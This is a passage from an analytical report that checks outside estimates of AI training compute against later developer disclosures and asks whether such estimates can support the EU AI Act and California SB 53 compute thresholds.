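| Llama 3 405B | SemiAnalysis | About 5e25 FLOP (June 2024) | 3.8e25 FLOP (July 2024) | 1.3 (too high) | Mixed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Epoch AI | 3.3e24 FLOP (January 2025) | 3.7e24 FLOP (May 2025) | 1.1 (too low) | Calculation |
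| DeepSeek-R1, training after V3 | Epoch AI | 500,000 chip-hours (January 2025) | 147,000 chip-hours (September 2025) | 3.4 (too high) | Inference |

Llama 3 405B falls between the two grades because Meta had announced its approximate size but not its token count. Epoch AI rounded its result for V3 to 3e24 FLOP, and using the rounded figure would raise the factor error from 1.1 to 1.2.

The next table shows how many estimates fall within a factor of two, three or ten of the true compute. It lists Epoch AI's leave-one-out tests of benchmark imputation separately because Epoch AI already knew the true compute of those models. Each model counts once.

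| Group | Number | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation tests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inference test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All four | 4 | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) | 4 (100%) |
| Benchmark leave-one-out tests | 6 | 3 (50%) | 4 (67%) | 6 (100%) |

### One estimate, three possible scores

Whether every estimate falls within a factor of 10 depends on how we score R1. Epoch AI estimated both its chip time and its FLOP, with very different errors. The result also changes if we include V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from.

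| Quantity | Epoch AI's estimate | Best later figure | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours spent on R1 after V3 | 500,000 | 147,000 | 3.4 |
| FLOP of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 6.1e23 | 6.1e21 to 1.8e22 | 34 to 100 |
| FLOP of R1-Zero, including V3 | 3.9e24 | 3.7e24 | 1.05 |

The scorecard uses chip-hours because DeepSeek disclosed them. The FLOP figures for reinforcement learning are less certain because they are recalculations that use the batch size of a smaller DeepSeek model. If they are right, the estimate is off by more than the factor of 31 that Epoch AI allows for its Speculative entries, and only three of the four estimates in the scorecard are within a factor of 10.

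The last row is closest to what Epoch AI's database records, because Epoch AI includes a base model's training in the total. On that measure, the estimate for R1-Zero was almost exact. Reinforcement learning was such a small part of the total that even a hundredfold error in estimating it made little difference, and the slight underestimate for V3 partly offset that error.

### How little four cases prove

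Suppose that a share p of all estimates fall within some factor of the true value. If the cases are independent, the chance that n estimates all do so is pⁿ. We can then ask how low p could be before a perfect record became very unlikely, meaning a chance of less than 5%. The answer is the 95% lower bound:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Number of estimates, all within the factor | 95% lower bound on the true share |
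|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

All four estimates in the scorecard are within a factor of 10 if we score R1 in chip-hours. But with only four estimates, the true share within a factor of 10 could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that at least 90% of estimates fall within a given factor, we would need 29 estimates, all within that factor.

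The results within a factor of 2 are even weaker evidence, because one of the four estimates missed. With three successes in four, the corresponding lower bound is 25% and the upper bound is 99%. Even if only half of all outside estimates were within a factor of 2, the chance of three or more successes in four would be 31%.

The leave-one-out tests are also inconclusive. All six estimates fell within a factor of 10, which gives a lower bound of 61% on the true share. Three of the six fell within a factor of 2, which is compatible with any true share from 15% to 85%.

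Even these bounds are too generous, because they assume that the cases are independent and typical. Two of the four estimates in the scorecard come from the same article and cover a base model and a model built on it. The developers of all four models also published a lot about them. For closed models, the single inference test gives a lower bound of 5%, which is almost uninformative.

How operation counting works is a better reason to trust it than its success rate. If the model's size and token count are right, the estimate can be wrong only because the rule omits some operations, such as attention, or because the model has an unusual design. The T5 and V3 estimates were both slightly too low, which fits this explanation. There is no similar reason to expect a small error when an outsider has to guess the size of a cluster, the length of a run or the settings for reinforcement learning.

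### Where more tests could come from

The scorecard is incomplete, and Llama 2 70B is a promising addition. Meta's July 2024 comparison with Llama 3 405B implies that Llama 2 70B took a little under 8e23 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI's database lists 8.4e23. If a copy of the database from before Meta's statement has the same value, this would be another calculation test, with a factor error of about 1.1.

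The table in which Google disclosed T5's compute also gives totals for three of its other language models, Meena (1.12e23 FLOP), GShard-600B (1.33e22) and Switch Transformer (8.22e22). Any outside estimate of their compute from before April 2021 could be added to the scorecard. PaLM 2, Grok-1 and recent Qwen, Nemotron and Kimi models might allow further comparisons, but each would need an outside estimate dated before the developer's figure.

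Some models can't be used to test the accuracy of outside estimates. Epoch AI's entry for Inflection-2 copies the developer's total, and there is no exact final total to compare estimates with for Llama 4 Behemoth, gpt-oss-120b or the Claude models of 2026.

Old copies of the database could also allow a better test than counting how many estimates fall within a fixed factor. The March 2026 copy on DataHub has fields for the lower and upper bounds on a model's training compute. Where Epoch AI has filled them in, researchers could check whether a later disclosure falls inside that model's own range, rather than the broad range for its confidence label.

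### Do the errors lean high or low?

Of the four estimates, the two calculation tests are too low, by factors of 1.1 and 1.2, and those for Llama 3 405B and R1 are too high. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the estimates are too high by a factor of 1.3, almost entirely because of R1.

Benchmark imputation may also overestimate compute slightly. Of the seven leave-one-out results that Epoch AI listed, five are too high and two are too low, and the average estimate is 1.4 times the true compute. This is weak evidence of bias, because even if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, five or more of seven estimates would be too high 23% of the time.

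The largest documented errors are all overestimates, but developers may be more willing to correct overestimates than underestimates. A company that wants to appear efficient has more reason to publish its true figure when outsiders have guessed too high.

### Why utilisation can't explain the largest errors

Outsiders often have to guess how close the chips came to their peak speed, but a bad guess seldom causes a very large error. Patterson and colleagues published measured speeds for Google's four large language models, which range from 28% to 39% of the chips' peak. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and training days, and assumed 40%, would have been off by these factors:

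| Model | Measured share of peak speed | Factor error from assuming 40% |
|---|---|---|
| GShard-600B | 39% | 1.02 |
| T5-11B | 37% | 1.1 |
| Meena | 34% | 1.2 |
| Switch Transformer | 28% | 1.4 |

GPT-3's training compute would have been harder to estimate. OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion FLOP per second on chips with a peak of 125 trillion, a utilization of about 20%, although other published figures are nearer 25%. Assuming 40% instead of 20% would have doubled the estimate.

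Google found errors of a similar size in two online carbon calculators, which estimate emissions from details such as chip type, running time and location. For the training runs in Google's paper, one calculator gave between 0.53 and 1.64 times the emissions that Google had worked out from its measurements, and the other between 0.91 and 2.42 times. So even with added uncertainty about energy use and the electricity supply, an outsider who has the basic facts about a run can usually get within a factor of about two, and a much larger error requires a mistake about what the developer did.

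### An estimate that was 88 times too high

The best-documented example of such a mistake is a 2019 estimate of carbon emissions, for which Google later published enough detail to trace the whole error. The estimate isn't in the scorecard because it concerns the energy used to search for a better design rather than the compute used to train a language model.

Google's researchers looked for an improved version of the Transformer using neural architecture search, in which software trains many candidate designs and keeps the best. They tried 15,000 candidates, which took 979 million training steps in total, and called the winner the Evolved Transformer. Emma Strubell and two colleagues then estimated that the search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of research on AI's emissions, compares this to the lifetime emissions of five American cars.

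Strubell and her colleagues used the correct number of steps. They assumed that each step involved a full-size model and that eight Nvidia P100 chips worked on it together:

8 chips × 979 million steps × 0.00028 hours = 2.2 million chip-hours

In fact, Google's researchers had saved time by testing the designs on a small version of the task, and had scaled up only the best ones. They used a smaller model, which made each step 2.3 times cheaper, and an eighth as much data per step, so one chip was enough:

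1 chip × 979 million steps × 0.00012 hours = 117,000 chip-hours

This reduces the estimated emissions from 284 tonnes to 15.2 tonnes, a factor of 18.7. The rest of the error came from the hardware and the data centre. Google ran the search on its own TPU v2 chips, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as P100s. Its data centre also used less energy for cooling and other overheads than the American average. These corrections bring the estimate down to 3.2 tonnes.

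| Assumption in the 2019 estimate | What Google did | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size model | Smaller model | 2.3 |
| Full amount of data per step, on eight chips | An eighth of the data, on one chip | 8 |
| P100 chips | TPU v2 chips | 3.3 |
| 58% extra energy for overheads | 10% extra | 1.4 |
| Average American electricity | Electricity at Google's Georgia site | About 1 |
| All together | | 88 |

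The last three factors matter for emissions but not for training compute. At the speed Google measured for the full-size model on P100s, 2.2 million chip-hours would be 5.3e22 FLOP, but Google's total for the search is 2.9e21 FLOP. A compute estimate based on the same assumptions would therefore have been about 18 times too high, still outside a factor of 10.

It is debatable whether the full factor of 88 counts as an error. Strubell and her colleagues were estimating what the search would emit on ordinary chips in an average American data centre, not at Google. For that question, only the factor of 18.7 is a mistake. The corrected figures come from Google, which had an interest in showing that its emissions were low. But the researchers who ran the search, and so knew what it had involved, helped write the correction. They acknowledged that their original paper had scattered the necessary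 details over several sections, which made the mistake easy to make.

Other people made the error worse. Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, counted more than 1,000 papers that cite the 2019 study for the emissions of AI models. Some of these papers treated the one-time emissions of the search as the emissions from training a single model. Training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 120 chip-hours, costs about $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so these papers overstated its emissions by a factor of almost 120,000. Patterson and colleagues also traced a widely read forecast to the 2019 study. The forecast warned that training a future model could cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

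### Assuming that everything was full-size

Like the architecture-search estimate, the R1 estimate used the right kind of formula and a roughly correct number of steps, but greatly overstated the size of each step.

An estimate's final error may not reflect how accurate its inputs were, because input errors can cancel or compound. For R1, an overestimate of the chips' speed cancelled most of the error in chip-hours, while for the architecture search, nearly every wrong assumption raised the result.

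Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* later repeated the R1 estimate of about 6e23 FLOP and suggested that it could serve as a baseline for estimating the compute of OpenAI's o1. It acknowledged many uncertainties, including that the two models might differ in size. But an outsider who used this baseline would have carried the error in the R1 estimate over to o1, a closed model for which no disclosure was available to reveal the error.

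Hardware announcements can also lead outsiders to overestimate training compute. Meta had promised a training run on 100,000 H100s for Llama 4, which could have produced about 3e26 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. It then announced that Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, was training on 32,000 chips, with 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. The parameter and token counts give 5.2e25 FLOP, so an estimate based on the earlier promise would have been almost six times as high.

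## Are the estimates good enough for laws with compute thresholds?

Outside estimates are accurate enough to help a regulator decide which developers to question, but they often can't settle whether a particular model is above a legal threshold. The laws rely on developers to calculate their own totals, and outside estimates have no legal force.

### The thresholds in late 2026

| Law | Threshold | Status | What developers report | Is the compute figure public? |
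|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 | Estimated training compute, to the European Commission | No |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Transparency reports, to the public; serious safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The law doesn't require one |
| US executive order of 2023 | 1e26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Large training runs and safety test results, to the federal government | No |

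The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model trained with less compute if it has similar capabilities or impact. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

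The EU threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review", and no change is known.

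SB 53 also counts later retraining towards a model's total compute, as Zhang Ying noted in a 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu. The law requires a transparency report only for models above 1e26 FLOP, no matter how capable a smaller model is. If California counts compute the way Anthropic does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold.

### What developers tell the European Commission

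In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to estimate a model's compute before the main pretraining run, which they can do because they have to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above 1e25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain the calculation. The Commission promises to protect trade secrets in the data it collects.

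Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a developer reports 2.0e25 FLOP, for example, the true value should be between 1.4e25 and 2.6e25, so the reported figure should be off by a factor of at most about 1.4. Three of the four outside estimates in the scorecard would have met this standard, but the developers of those three models had published most of the information needed.

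An outsider who knew the exact chip-hours could also barely meet the standard. If utilisation was between 30% and 50% and the outsider assumed 40%, the true compute would be between 75% and 125% of the estimate. The Commission's examples of the hardware-time method assume 50% utilisation. If the chips had reached only 30%, the true compute would be 60% of the estimate, outside the permitted margin.

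The law also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*). No published list is known. Outsiders could use such a list to check which models Epoch AI had placed on the right side of the threshold, but not how accurate its compute figures were.

### The chance that a model is above the threshold

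Whether an estimate is good enough depends on its distance from the threshold as well as its likely error. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges widely, from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, but the whole range is above the EU threshold and does not exceed California's. A much narrower range of 8e24 to 1.2e25 would be less useful because it includes the EU threshold.

If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we can calculate the chance that a model is above the threshold. Take GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1e25 FLOP, and suppose that the 90% interval is ±10×:

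- On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 2.1e25 is 0.32 above 1e25.
- A factor of 10 is 1 on this scale. In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so one standard deviation is 1 ÷ 1.645, or 0.61.
- The estimate is therefore 0.32 ÷ 0.61, or 0.53 standard deviations above the threshold. About 70% of the curve lies above that threshold.

The next table gives the same probability for other estimates and for the three ranges that Epoch AI uses in its database.

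| Estimate (FLOP) | ±3× (Confident) | ±10× (Likely) | ±31× (Speculative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e24 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 1.1e25 | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2.1e25 | 87% | 70% | 64% |
| 3.8e25 | 98% | 83% | 74% |
| 1e26 | Over 99% | 95% | 86% |

An estimate of 1.1e25 FLOP is almost no help in telling which side of the threshold the model is on, even with the narrowest range. To be 95% sure that a model is above the threshold, an outsider would need an estimate of at least 3e25 FLOP with a Confident label, 1e26 with a Likely label or 3.1e26 with a Speculative one.

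These probabilities are based only on the estimate and its label, so other evidence can change them. For example, most of the figures seriously proposed for GPT-4 are above 1e25 FLOP, so the chance that it exceeded the threshold is probably higher than the 64% implied by its Speculative label.

### Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP

In its 2025 list, Epoch AI judged that 33 models were trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. It listed another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. For some of the 22, the range of the estimate crossed the threshold. For others, Epoch had too little information to make an estimate, but the model's ranking or the developer's resources suggested that its training compute might have reached the threshold.

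Many models on the main list are also close calls. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, 13 are below 3e25 FLOP, and Epoch AI tagged eight of those 13 "Low-precision". If each of the list's 14 Low-precision estimates had a 90% range of ±10×, the bell-curve calculation would imply that about four of those 14 models were really below the threshold. With ranges of ±3×, the expected number would be two or three.

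Some of the 22 models that Epoch AI placed below the threshold may also have exceeded it. Mistakes in the two groups could partly cancel out, so the total of 33 could be nearly right even if several models are in the wrong group. A researcher counting large models could still use that total, but it wouldn't help a developer wrongly accused of failing to notify the Commission.

The list is also out of date for enforcement because it stops in mid-2025. For models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the Commission gave developers until 2 August 2027 to comply, and nearly all the models that Epoch AI sorted have this later deadline. The list doesn't include the newer models, for which regulators could most use an independent check.

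Different models are close to California's higher threshold of 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is below it, while the midpoint of its later hardware-based estimate is above it. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 also includes values on both sides of the threshold.

### When the law counts different compute

Even a perfect estimate of a training run's compute could put a model on the wrong side of the EU threshold, because the Commission counts some compute that outsiders usually leave out. The largest difference may be the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is text generated by a model for use in training. If the data isn't publicly accessible, developers must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute used for text they discarded.

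Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It generates 30 trillion tokens with another model of the same size and keeps a tenth of them as part of the training data. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter:

Training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3e24 FLOP

Generating data: 2 × 70 billion × 30 trillion = 4.2e24 FLOP

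The legal total is 1.05e25 FLOP, just above the threshold. An outsider who knew the exact model size and token count, but not how the developer made the data, would have reported 6.3e24 FLOP and placed the model below the threshold.

The Commission also excludes some compute:

- failed experiments and research that only taught the developer's staff something
- safety tests and other evaluations
- training a larger model whose abilities the developer transfers to the new one
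- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

An estimate based on total chip-hours might include several of these. Outsiders would find it hard to subtract them, because developers rarely say how much compute each one took.

### Trends survive errors that individual cases don't

Estimates that are too rough to determine whether one model crosses a legal threshold can still be used to measure growth across many models. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and a researcher has estimates for 50 models released evenly over five years. If the errors are independent and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 10 of the true value, the measured growth has a 90% chance of falling between 3.6-fold and 5.6-fold a year. If each estimate is instead within a factor of 3 with the same probability,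 that range narrows to between 4.0-fold and 5.0-fold.

Random errors have less effect on the trend because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel, but adding more models does not narrow the range for any one of the 50 models.

A bias shared by all the estimates wouldn't average out. If every estimate were three times too high, the estimated growth rate would still be right, but models would seem to reach a given threshold eight or nine months too early. A bias that changed over time would distort the estimated growth rate too. If estimates were accurate at the start of the five years but rose gradually to three times too high by the end, true growth of 4.5-fold a year would look like 5.6-fold.

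Such a change is plausible, because outsiders now depend more on benchmark scores, which tend to make newer models look larger than they are. Missing models can also bias a trend. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had a compute figure. Collecting more estimates of the same kind wouldn't fix either problem.

### Finding missing notifications

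The best regulatory use for outside estimates is to find developers that should have notified the Commission but didn't. The Commission could compare a public list of large models with the notifications it has received and ask about any that are missing. The estimates would only need to be accurate enough to justify asking, since the developer could then supply its records. If the developer had broken the duty to notify, the Commission could itself classify the model and fine the developer.

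For this purpose, even a 53% chance that a model is above the threshold is reason enough to ask. The Commission might also ask about models with estimates below the threshold. To include every model with at least a 5% chance of exceeding 1e25 FLOP, it would need to ask about models with Confident estimates above 3.3e24 and Likely estimates above 1e24. This would catch more missing notifications but also produce many unnecessary questions.

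Outside lists could save work for the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. The office has over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Epoch AI's 2025 projections ranged from about 10 to 80 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2027, and more models will exceed the EU's lower threshold.

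The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Zhang put the number of recipients at more than 30. It isn't publicly known whether the AI Office used outside compute estimates to choose them.

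In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list external verification as an advantage of compute thresholds. One of the four authors is Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla. The study suggests protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large computing clusters and comparing two estimation methods. Companies that rent out chips could also help to verify how much compute a developer used without seeing its confidential research.

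The main objection is that outside estimates are least reliable for the most secretive developers. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that, of the companies developing reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. A developer trying to avoid notification would have a strong incentive to publish as little as possible.

Imprecise estimates are less of a problem when applying the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP to the largest companies. OpenAI and Google have so much hardware that a regulator can suspect their leading models exceeded the threshold without a precise estimate. Precision matters more for a less prominent developer whose model is near the EU threshold, and for California's threshold, where even estimates for OpenAI's models can fall on either side.

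Outside estimates also usually arrive late. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts, but outsiders seldom have enough evidence to estimate a model's compute until its release. They may never learn about a model that a company keeps for its own use. Whether the EU rules cover such models is disputed. Zhang points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, while Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that unreleased models may still be covered. If they are, regulators will have to find them through company records, chip suppliers or whistleblowers, because Epoch AI's list includes only models that developers have publicly disclosed.
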